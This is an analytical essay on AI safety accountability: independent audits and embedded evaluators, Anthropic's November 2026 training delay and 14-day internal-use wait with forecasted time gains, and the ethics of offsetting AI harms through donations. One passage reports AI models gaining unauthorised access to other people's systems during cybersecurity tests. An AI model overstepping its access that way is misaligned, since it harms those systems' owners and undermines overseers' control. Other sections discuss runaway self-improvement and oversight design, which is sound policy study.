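The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often use 0.8 as a rough warning level in discrimination cases. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

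For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted the notice that the law requires for job applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by failing to post an audit. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such a tool. Nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, possibly because employers with worse results decided the law did not apply to them, which would be adverse selection again.

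Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, auditors for the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while their own review of the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

### Embedded evaluators and licensed auditors

AI companies are now offering auditors more access. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving this access in October, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators who have relevant expertise, hold no equity in the company they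 evaluate and do not depend on it financially.

Embedding evaluators inside a company should help most with the first step, because they can notice problems that nobody thought to include in a report and ask about them the same day. It could make the third step harder, because people find it awkward to criticise colleagues they see every day. US bank regulators rotate their lead examiners partly for this reason.

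The comparison with banks fails at the fifth step because a bank supervisor works for the government, which can order the bank to change. Gyges is right that METR has no such power and that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Ending it would hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat, especially now that it has publicly promised this access, but Anthropic might accept that damage when the stakes were highest.

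In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could request redactions and withdraw without public notice. METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) described the exercise as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

Fathom, an American nonprofit, wants governments to license private "independent verification organisations" that would check AI systems against agreed safety goals. Some versions of the proposal would also give a degree of legal protection to companies that pass, which would make a lenient audit more valuable to them.

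A licence can keep out incompetent auditors, but it won't make the remaining ones independent if companies still choose among them. Gujarat's auditors already had to hold a certificate from the regulator when they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59% actually did. New rules about who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work changed their behaviour.

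| What Gujarat had | METR's work at Anthropic | What a law on AI audits could add |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Anthropic chooses its evaluators | A regulator assigns them from a licensed list |
| Payment from a central fund | Donors pay METR, and companies provide free use of models | A levy on all large developers |
| Surprise back-checks | Several evaluators, but no announced rechecks of one another's work | A second team repeats a sample of the tests |
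| A regulator that can close a factory | Anthropic decides what to do | A regulator can delay training or release |

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because few organisations have the skills and a company will resist showing its secrets to several of them. This reluctance is reasonable, since METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A regulator could still choose between two or three qualified teams, or rotate them every couple of years. Back-checks look easier, since a second team would need to see only a small part of the evidence.

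New York's experience suggests that a law should also name the companies and models it covers, instead of letting companies decide, and should specify what happens after a bad result.

### The case for imperfect audits

None of these reforms is in place at Anthropic, but the existing audits are still useful. Without METR, the public would know only that AI had not yet doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's private estimate was close to a doubling, but journalists and academics had no access to it, and a rival company could not have published it credibly. Anthropic could have published the estimate itself but chose vaguer wording.

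Preparing for an audit can also uncover a problem before the auditor has examined anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to someone else's systems. In August, staff collecting material for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

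Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company notified everyone affected. Anthropic might eventually have found the missing transcripts by itself, but it hadn't noticed them until it had to give someone else a complete set.

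Whether an audit like this is good enough depends on the alternative. METR's reviews are clearly better than no outside scrutiny, since they have corrected misleading documents and exposed security flaws. But a voluntary audit could easily do more harm than good if it persuaded legislators not to create a government inspector with the same access and the power to stop a training run. There is little sign of that so far. Amodei has used Anthropic's arrangement with METR to argue for a law that would put evaluators inside every leading laboratory, and METR's president, Chris Painter, gave evidence to the US Senate in September on how to anticipate incidents involving AI agents.

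## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Unlike most AI safety commitments, Anthropic's training delay can be measured in days. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, along with a promise to wait before using new models in research. By 2 December, outsiders had published estimates of how much time each measure would gain.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November and will now start in January at the earliest. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company had decided the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will wait longer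 if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's plans for the extra time include fixing vulnerabilities, building highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning up training data and replacing outside software with its own, according to a TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). More than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who moved in recent months. They include several of the most senior leaders of capabilities teams, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

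Anthropic is still running smaller-scale research experiments, which Amodei says in a footnote will let the company "make up some (but far from all) of the delay".

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work can continue during the wait, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

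Amodei wants a law to go much further and require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the wait. He aims to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. In the extreme case, each model would build the next without any human understanding the process. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction.

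### Six weeks in a close race

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could cut that lead by about half.

This is a good argument that the delay is a large sacrifice for Anthropic, but it gives little indication of how much safer the delay will make anyone. A company can give up much of its lead and gain almost no safety, for instance if it leaves its chips idle and doesn't fix its security weaknesses.

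Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what the delay cost the company. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster. But the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and other news could have moved the price.

### How much time the measures gain

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much both measures, and the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require, would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

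| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Delay divided by the length of one wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 5% to 7% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 100% |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 200% |
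| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | 264% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | About 70% to 100% |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | About 170% to 180% |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | 210% |

The two-week wait, if Anthropic keeps it up, gains far more time than the six-week delay that made the headlines. Lifland calls the wait "non-negligible" and thinks the delay matters less, though he suspects that 2 to 3 days is a slightly low estimate for it.

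The percentages for the repeated wait exceed 100% because the last column divides the gain from all the waits by the length of a single wait. If Anthropic trains six more models before superintelligence and waits 14 days each time, it will have waited 84 days in total and gained 37 days, or 44% of the time it spent waiting.

### Why research carries on during a wait

During a wait, Anthropic's researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use. Gould and Bostock point out that this model is only slightly behind the new one, so the company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given.

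A simplified formula shows the size of this loss. Let *w* be the length of the wait in days, *v*₀ the speed of research with the old model and *v*₁ the speed with the new one. If the next breakthrough needs a fixed amount of research and would take longer than the wait, the wait postpones it by

*w* × (1 − *v*₀/*v*₁)

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back 14 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 2.8 days. If the model doubles the speed of research, the same wait sets it back 7 days. A total setback of 37 days would take about 13 such waits in the first case, or five in the second.

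The AI Futures Project's model is more detailed than this, but the formula helps explain Amodei's comparison with a control rod. The wait adds little delay when new models are only slightly better than old ones, but it adds nearly its full length each time when each model greatly speeds up work on the next. That may be why Lifland estimates a longer delay to the later milestone, which lies further into the period of rapid progress.

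The pretraining delay gains little because it happens only once and research continues during it. Anthropic's researchers will spend the six weeks improving the methods for the January run, which may therefore produce a better model than a November run would have.

Amodei's footnote seems to contradict Lifland's estimate. Amodei says that continued research will make up far less than all of the delay, while Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days lost out of 42 implies that Anthropic recovers more than 90% of it. Both could be right, because they describe different dates. The next model could arrive a month late, and a much more dangerous model a year or two afterwards could arrive only a few days late.

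### Why 5% to 7% is not an achievement ratio

Anthropic claimed to have postponed one training run to make time for security and alignment work. It never claimed to have postponed dangerous capabilities by six weeks, so the 5% to 7% is not equivalent to the 16% that Probst and colleagues found for carbon credits. Readers who thought the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by six weeks credited it with 14 to 21 times as much time as Lifland estimates, but that was mostly their own inference.

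The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out whatever the security and alignment work achieves. Suppose the chance that someone steals the new model's weights is 10% if training starts in November, and six weeks of extra work reduces it to 8%. The delay would then cut the risk of theft by a fifth, even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all. If the work fails or runs late, the gain is only the 2 to 3 days.

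Timing matters particularly for security, because nobody can steal a model's weights before the model is trained. Security work that Anthropic finishes before training starts protects the model for as long as it exists. If Anthropic finished the same work in February, a valuable model would be exposed for several weeks. A delay can therefore reduce risk even if Anthropic would eventually have done the same security work without it.

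To measure this benefit, an evaluator would need to know how secure Anthropic's systems were when training would have started in November, and how secure they are when it does start. Anthropic says in the announcement that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Those repairs may be valuable, but they were done by 30 November, so they did not result from the extra time between the announcement and January.

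The transfer of staff probably helps both by adding people to safety work and by removing them from capabilities work. Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days covers only the pretraining delay, so the whole package probably slows Anthropic by more than that. How much more depends on who moves, how much of their old work AI models can do, and whether Anthropic hires replacements.

It is also uncertain whether the delay was additional. Under StanislavKrym's post, the commenter who suspected a natural gap between training runs suggested that Anthropic might be using its chips for the later stages of training other models. Another commenter replied that Amodei had made the promise so publicly that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. This reply is partly persuasive, since Amodei named both the original month and the new one, and many employees would know if the November date was invented.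 But employees are less likely to report a real delay that happened to be convenient. The evaluators Anthropic is now embedding could settle the question by looking at the training schedule as it stood in October.

### What the forecasts assume

Lifland's estimates and those of Gould and Bostock both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. An error in how that model treats the automation of research would probably affect both. The figures are also medians of wide ranges, and nobody can yet check the model against a case in which AI fully automated its own development.

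Lifland's estimates for waits of 60 to 90 days are generous because they assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic's promise covers models that advance the frontier of capabilities. If the company applied it to two major models a year but not to the updates between them, its researchers would nearly always have a recently improved model to work with, and each wait would slow them only a little.

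The delay's effect also depends on when the 14 days begin. A company can use a half-trained version of a model before training formally ends, and it may already take several days to test a finished model before letting staff use it. If Anthropic used to spend five days on this testing, a 14-day wait adds only nine days.

The estimates of 2 and 4 weeks also assume that Anthropic keeps the wait in place throughout the period when AI progress accelerates, but Amodei has promised only an experiment. By the formula above, a company that waited once and then gave up would gain a few days. This permanence problem is more serious for the wait than for the pretraining delay, because almost all of the wait's benefit comes from repeating it. The pressure to stop waiting would also be greatest when a new model offered the largest advantage, which is when the wait would do the most good.

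### Would rivals speed up?

A delay postpones a milestone for the world only if it slows the company that would otherwise reach it first. Suppose Anthropic would fully automate AI research on day 300 and a rival on day 310. If the 14-day delay moves Anthropic to day 314, the rival gets there first, and the world reaches the milestone 10 days later instead of 14.

Those four lost days are not leakage, because the rival has done nothing differently. But if the delay led the rival to speed up and reach the milestone on day 304, leakage would cut the gain to four days. If the rival sped up enough to reach it on day 295, the delay would have brought the milestone forward.

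| Case | Milestone reached on day | Days gained | Share of the 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 300 | 0 | |
| Anthropic waits, no rival | 314 | 14 | 100% |
| Anthropic waits, rival 10 days behind | 310 | 10 | 71% |
| The same rival speeds up by 6 days | 304 | 4 | 29% |
| The same rival speeds up by 15 days | 295 | −5 | −36% |

These dates are invented. There is no good evidence yet about how rivals will respond. Constantin notes that a day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, which suggests that a close competitor is also getting a lot of help from AI in its research. The leap is not evidence of leakage, because it came before the announcement. Better evidence would be a competitor moving a training run forward after 30 November, or hiring researchers who left Anthropic because of the delay.

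Rivals could also slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence leads others to race. If he is right, a slower Anthropic should put less pressure on rivals. Amodei expects imitation for a different reason. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

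Mowshowitz sees a weakness in that mechanism. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so competitors may overestimate how much recruits care about them. For a waiting period, this would do no obvious harm, since it would encourage other companies to adopt one. But copying a waiting period slows a company down in the race, and Amodei's examples may not carry over to a practice with such a large drawback.

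### Häggström's objection

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the delay is far too small for the danger. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he corrects the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver should stop the car.

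His calculation assumes that Anthropic can no longer stop runaway self-improvement six generations of Claude after it starts. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. He calls this optimistic because it also assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days, less than half of his, supports him on that point.

Häggström's deeper complaint is that Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be right but will not adopt one unless his competitors do too. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

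Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post puts rough numbers on this position. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet, because it gives the lead to a more dangerous developer.

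That conclusion changes if stopping might persuade others to slow down. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and suppose that a general slowdown raises the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Stopping is then the better choice if

0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8

which requires *q* to be above 57%. But if Anthropic's own chance of success is 65% rather than 80%, *q* needs to be above only 14%. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, as well as on whether they would follow its example. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high estimate of its own safety.

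Lifland also wants much more than Amodei offers, but for a different purpose. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China's government seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

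The proposed law also looks modest by Amodei's own standard. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, and Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as hoping for "an extra year or two". Their 126 days is about a third of one year, and the 37 days from Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a tenth. Amodei's wider plan would also let the government block training or deployment when safety has not kept pace with capabilities. That power could add much more time, depending on how often officials used it.

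### From an experiment to a law

The best case for the 14-day wait is that it tests a practice before a law requires it. Lifland, who wants a longer wait, thinks this one is worth practising. Anthropic can find out how well its staff manage without the newest model and how to stop them using it by accident. It can also record when its safety tests find problems. If serious problems often appear in the second week, that would strongly support a longer wait. If nearly all of them appear in the first three days, legislators would know that, without better tests, a longer wait would be useful only as a delay.

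A law would need tighter wording than Anthropic's promise. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, published a design nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay:

- The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of the model.
- The waiting period starts then. It might last 10 days at first and later rise to 90.
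- Until it ends, the developer can use that version only for safety testing, though it can keep training it.
- The rule covers a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
- In an emergency, the auditor can release one version early to deal with a specific incident.

The fingerprint would deal with the uncertainty about when a wait begins, and the rule for whole families would stop a company from quietly using a half-trained version. Someone would still have to judge what counts as "substantially more capable". The design also names an auditor, whereas Anthropic's promise relies mainly on Anthropic to enforce the wait.

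The proposal deliberately does not restrict training. If the law also blocked the next training run, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing. Algorithmic improvements would also accumulate during the pause, so the next run could make a larger jump in capability. The second point also applies to Anthropic's six-week delay. A sudden jump can be more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, because evaluators have fewer intermediate models to learn from. This is probably not a serious problem after six weeks, but it would be in a long training pause that allowed research to continue.

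The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, in which only models trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. It also favours limiting how much computing power companies use for AI research. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about which approach is more promising. Amodei would rather block particular models when they cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

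The voluntary wait would do harm if it persuaded legislators to drop the longer one. So far, Amodei has used it to argue for the opposite. He presents 14 days as a small first step. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. According to Mowshowitz, he also wants companies that comply with AI laws to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

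A 60-day law could more easily displace something stronger, because the head of a leading AI company supports it and legislators can point to its simple number. A 60-day wait that gained four months would be better than no law, but it would be a poor substitute for a limit on computing power that would gain a year, if Congress were otherwise ready to pass one.

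## Donating to AI safety to cancel the harm of using or building AI

Companies rarely say that a safety commitment makes up for a risk they create, but some individuals do say this about their donations, which makes those donations offsets in the full sense. These donors think their own use of AI, or their work helping to build it, does some harm, and they give money to AI safety organisations to cancel that harm.

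### The price of a chatbot subscription

Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, estimated how much users of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, would have to donate to offset the harm of their subscriptions. A subscription adds to an AI company's revenue, which helps it raise money from investors and build more powerful models sooner. Dickens thinks there is a good chance that one of these models will eventually kill everyone, and that donations to safety work can make this less likely.

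For each dollar that a subscriber spends, the donation needed is

*m* × *r* × *H* / *T*

- *m* is how much a dollar of revenue adds to the company's valuation. Dickens uses about 7, which was typical of startups in 2025, although investors valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue that year.
- *r* is the share of its valuation that a company raises from investors and spends, between 5% and 20%.
- *H* is the yearly cost of cancelling all the harm that AI developers do. Dickens assumes that safety organisations spend $30 million to $100 million a year and would need 10 to 100 times as much, which gives $300 million to $10 billion.
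- *T* is what the developers spend in a year, which Dickens puts at $66 billion for 2026.

A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year. At *m* = 7, that revenue adds $1,680 to the company's valuation. If *r* is 10%, the company spends an extra $168, which is about 2.5 billionths of $66 billion. If *H* is $2 billion, the subscriber owes about $5 a year, or 2 cents per dollar of the subscription.

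Dickens's own results are higher, with a median of 6 cents per dollar and a mean of 87 cents. The mean is much higher than the median because it includes a few very expensive possibilities. For example, if nine out of ten equally likely cases required 6 cents and the tenth required $8.16, the median would be 6 cents and the mean would be 87 cents.

*H* probably accounts for most of the gap. Dickens calls it the hardest number to estimate, and its range spans a factor of 33, compared with a factor of 4 for *r*. But the stated ranges are too narrow to explain the mean. With *m* at 7 and *r* and *H* at the top of their ranges, the result is only 21 cents, and raising *m* to 36 brings it to $1.09. The model must therefore assign some probability to values far outside these ranges.

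The mean required donation may also be the wrong amount to give. Suppose a subscription dollar does 6 units of harm, and a donated dollar removes either 100 units or 1, with equal probability. The required donation is then either 6 cents or $6, which averages $3.03. But a donated dollar removes 50.5 units on average, so 12 cents is enough to cancel the harm in expectation. Averaging the required donations gives too high a figure when the uncertainty is about how much good a donation does, but the right one when it is about how much harm the subscription does.

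The spending figure looks too low. Dickens lists three companies that raised about $63 billion in 2025, and assumes that they account for half of the industry's spending and that the money will last 18 months. That gives $84 billion a year, not $66 billion. According to its president, OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If *T* doubled and nothing else changed, the donation would halve. But developers that spend twice as much probably do more harm, and if *H* doubled too, the donation would stay the same.

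Heavy users may not fit the model. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that the maximum usage on a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at the rates software developers pay. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than those rates, but the company would break even on such a customer only if its costs were below 1.5% of them. Such a user might leave OpenAI with less money for new models, unless investors reward the company for the extra usage.

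Dickens decided to donate $240 a year on top of earlier donations, a dollar for each dollar spent on Claude. The donation is therefore additional, and it displaced nothing because Dickens already had the subscription. For someone who subscribes only because the offset is cheap, the substitution share *s* is 1, and the offset at best breaks even.

### A pledge for people who build AI

In an online debate in 2026, a safety researcher at OpenAI proposed that safety staff at AI companies pledge not to work on capabilities. Another participant suggested something closer to a carbon offset, in which employees would donate to safety causes to cancel some or all of the harm their work does by making AI more capable. This participant asked what share of salary that would take, with possible answers from 1% to 200% or more.

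One person who replied estimated that the employee would have to donate around 100% of their salary on average, with a lot of variation. They guessed that a unit of safety does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capability does harm. But safety is hard to buy with money, so the employee would still have to donate most of their salary.

The participant who had proposed the offset favoured donating 10% of salary. They estimated that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and that the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1 if every employee gave 10%. This is true only if companies spend all their money on salaries. If salaries are a fifth of spending, the donations come to 2% of the total and the ratio falls only to about 50 to 1. Even at 10 to 1, the donations might not cancel the harm.

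An older calculation started from a 2017 guess that $10 million could remove 1% of the catastrophic risk from AI. At that rate, removing all of it would cost $1 billion, or $50,000 for each of the 20,000 AI researchers then thought to exist. The calculation's weak point is its assumption that removing the last 1% would cost no more than removing the first.

### Objections to the pledge

Some participants doubted that anyone could put a price on the harm. One wrote that some ways of helping the world can't be traded against some ways of harming it. The participant who proposed the offset answered that governments already charge companies for noise and pollution, and that offsets seem reasonable if the numbers are right. A donor who is unsure of the numbers can give several times the estimate. That helps if the donor is unsure how large the harm is, but not if the donation itself might do harm.

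A second worry was that employees who donate to a cause they believe in have a reason to keep earning and to do whatever the company asks, because their next bonus will do so much good. One participant's solution was to "burn" everything above about $100,000 a year by giving it to a random, ineffective charity. This would remove most of the financial temptation and make it easier to resist pressure from managers. But an employee on $500,000 would burn $400,000 a year, enough to pay two safety researchers $200,000 each.

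Whether the donation does more good than harm depends on what the employee would do without the offset. If they would stay in the job anyway, the donation is a gain. If the donation persuades them to stay, the harm from their continued work counts as displacement and could easily exceed the good the money does. The proposer recognised a related danger, moral licensing, for which the experimental evidence is mixed.

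Money given for safety may also speed up capabilities. Participants' main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Researchers presented it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and, in one participant's view, sped up the AI race a lot. In another case, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, gave about $9 million to Epoch AI, and three people from Epoch later founded a startup that makes training data to help AI replace human workers.

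Others think this danger is small. One researcher guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Another participant argued that alignment methods depend on the details of real systems, so anyone who refuses to advance capabilities at all will contribute little to alignment.

Donors who work on AI safety can also fund a different kind of safety work from their own. One participant pointed out that if a company's safety researcher donates to similar research, the job and the donation will both fail if the theory behind them is wrong. A gift to people who campaign for regulation, or who investigate the company from outside, would be a better hedge.

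The bluntest objection was that nobody can offset "creating a world ender". No payment can compensate people after they are all dead. But one engineer only slightly raises the probability that the world ends, and a donation could in principle lower that probability by as much.

Dickens's price, however, assumes that enough money would make AI safe, which Dickens calls "clearly false". If there is even a small chance that no amount would be enough, the mean price is infinite. The donor then has to ask instead whether a given sum removes at least as much risk as the job or subscription adds.

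### Flights, meat and murder

Philosophers and bloggers have debated offsets for wrongdoing for more than a decade. In *Ethics Offsets*, a 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander tests an offset by asking whether the people affected would rather you did both the harm and the donation than neither. A flight with a generous carbon offset easily passes this test.

Offsetting meat-eating is a harder case. Alexander cites estimates that $10 to $50 of advertising persuades one person to be vegetarian for a year. A meat-eater who gives $1,000 to such advertising would therefore persuade 20 to 100 people, which Alexander finds "weird but ethical". He then imagines a millionaire who murders an enemy and gives $334,000 to health charities, enough to save an estimated 100 lives. Few people would accept the murder, even though the donation would save more lives than the murder took.

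The first commenter asked why the traveller doesn't cancel the flight and still make the donation. Alexander replied that this reasoning ends with people giving away everything they have. He would rather people set aside a fixed share of their income for good causes and pay for offsets out of what is left. His rule also makes the offset more likely to be additional, because the money is what the donor would otherwise have spent on themselves. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) is closer to the commenter's view, arguing that people should offset their emissions but that avoiding them is morally better.

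In Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander argues that you can offset making the world worse, but not breaking a moral rule that a community relies on, such as the rule against murder. The size of the harm doesn't matter. A power plant can offset a million tonnes of carbon, but you can't make up for spitting in a stranger's face by paying to stop someone else from spitting.

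By this standard, a chatbot subscription is easy to offset, because no accepted rule forbids it. A job building AI is probably similar for now. But Alexander notes that campaigners may be trying to create a rule, and that someone who openly eats meat makes it harder to establish one against eating meat. In the pledge debate, the person who proposed the offset acknowledged the view that the AI safety movement should make capabilities work as unacceptable as murder, but did not fully agree with it. If that campaign could succeed, an engineer who advertises a 10% donation may weaken it by making the job look respectable, which would be a form of displacement that the price of the offset does not include.

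A scheme for eggs deals with another weakness of paying for vegetarian advertising, which is that it makes other people give up something the donor keeps. Under this scheme:

1. A farmer raises hens humanely and sells the eggs on the ordinary wholesale market, unlabelled.
2. An inspector checks the farm and issues one certificate per egg.
3. Anyone who eats an ordinary egg buys a certificate, which covers the farmer's extra costs.

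Eating the egg raises demand by one, and the certificate pays for one additional humane egg, so factory farms produce no more than before. If everyone took part, every egg would be humane. Paying for advertising while still eating meat doesn't work this way, because nothing would change if everyone did it. The scheme's proposer suggests a price of 50 cents an egg and thinks the scheme would be at least 10 to 100 times less cost-effective than the projects animal charities usually fund.

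The certificate works because it cancels the extra demand before any hen suffers. A donation to AI safety comes much later, after the subscription money has gone towards chips and staff. The donor hopes that unrelated research will make the resulting models less dangerous.

### When the same people get the protection

If a stranger complains that you are putting their life at risk, whether an offset answers the complaint depends on whom it protects. The philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) examine when a second action can cancel the risk from a first. In their examples, motorboats release a toxin into a river and expose the people downstream to a risk of death.

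*Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity's later reply to a critic, compares two boaters. Meg runs a machine that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat adds. Greg also removes as much as his boat adds, but from a different river. Nobody downstream of Meg is in more danger than if she had stayed at home, so she can answer the complaint that she endangered them. People on the river where Greg boats are in more danger, and telling them that another town is safer doesn't answer their complaint.

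Meg's trip may still change who gets ill, because the toxin ends up in different places. Barry and Cullity compare this to shaking the bag before someone draws a lottery ball, which may change who loses without making anyone more likely to lose.

For the risk of human extinction, an AI donor could be like Meg, because the subscription adds to a danger everyone faces and safety research that reduces it benefits everyone. For narrower harms, the donor is more like Greg. A grant for research on superintelligence does not protect a translator who loses work to AI or a family whose child a chatbot has encouraged to self-harm.

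*Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* takes a more permissive view. The essay argues that if the people put at risk are unjustly well off, doing more good elsewhere, such as saving lives threatened by malaria in poor countries, can sometimes outweigh compensating them. This could excuse some donors like Greg, but not one whose work endangers people who are already badly off.

Timing matters much more for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity accept that offsets often take effect after the emissions. They cite an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Because carbon stays in the air for more than a thousand years, offsetting it a year late leaves only about a thousandth of that harm, or roughly four hours of life. Safety research that arrives a year after an AI catastrophe would not help the victims at all.

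A donor also needs decent evidence that the gift will help, because Barry and Cullity judge risk by the probabilities that the available evidence supports, not by how sure the donor feels. Dickens admits to having "no clue" what it would cost to cancel the harm. The donor's answer to the stranger is weak if it relies on the 6-cent median, but better if the donor gives several dollars per dollar to a well-chosen project.

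### Can the right people be protected and the act still be wrong?

John, Askell and Wilkinson argue in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* that even Meg's defence fails. They imagine Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. She then has second thoughts and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. She doesn't know who will put it on, but it lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it. Nobody is in more danger than before, yet she has clearly done wrong.

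This shows that leaving everyone's risk unchanged is not always enough, and Barry and Cullity do not claim that it is. But Carolina fired in order to kill, while someone who subscribes to a chatbot wants help with an email. Many moral theories treat intended harm as worse than harm that is an unwanted side effect. John and colleagues reply that the two cases have the same causal structure, so a principled theory should treat them alike. That doesn't seem to follow, because a principled theory can take intentions into account.

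The argument that offsetting changes who is harmed is stronger for carbon than for AI extinction. Weather is chaotic, so emitting carbon in one place and removing it in another leads to different storms and different deaths than not emitting it. The offset therefore leaves some people worse off and helps others. If AI kills everyone, an offset can't have shifted the deaths from one group to another.

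They also strengthen the murder analogy. Suppose that helping other people can make at least one wrongful act permissible, and that if an act can be offset, so can one that is very slightly worse. Then, after enough small steps, a person could offset even burning down an occupied house. To avoid this conclusion, one must either reject all offsets of this kind or accept a sharp line between acts that hardly differ. An AI donor whose gift protects other people faces the same choice.

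### Paying someone else to stop

Paying another subscriber to cancel might be the purest offset for a subscription. The company's revenue would be the same as if neither person had acted, and no one would need to estimate *H*. But according to Barry and Cullity, this kind of offset does not justify imposing a risk.

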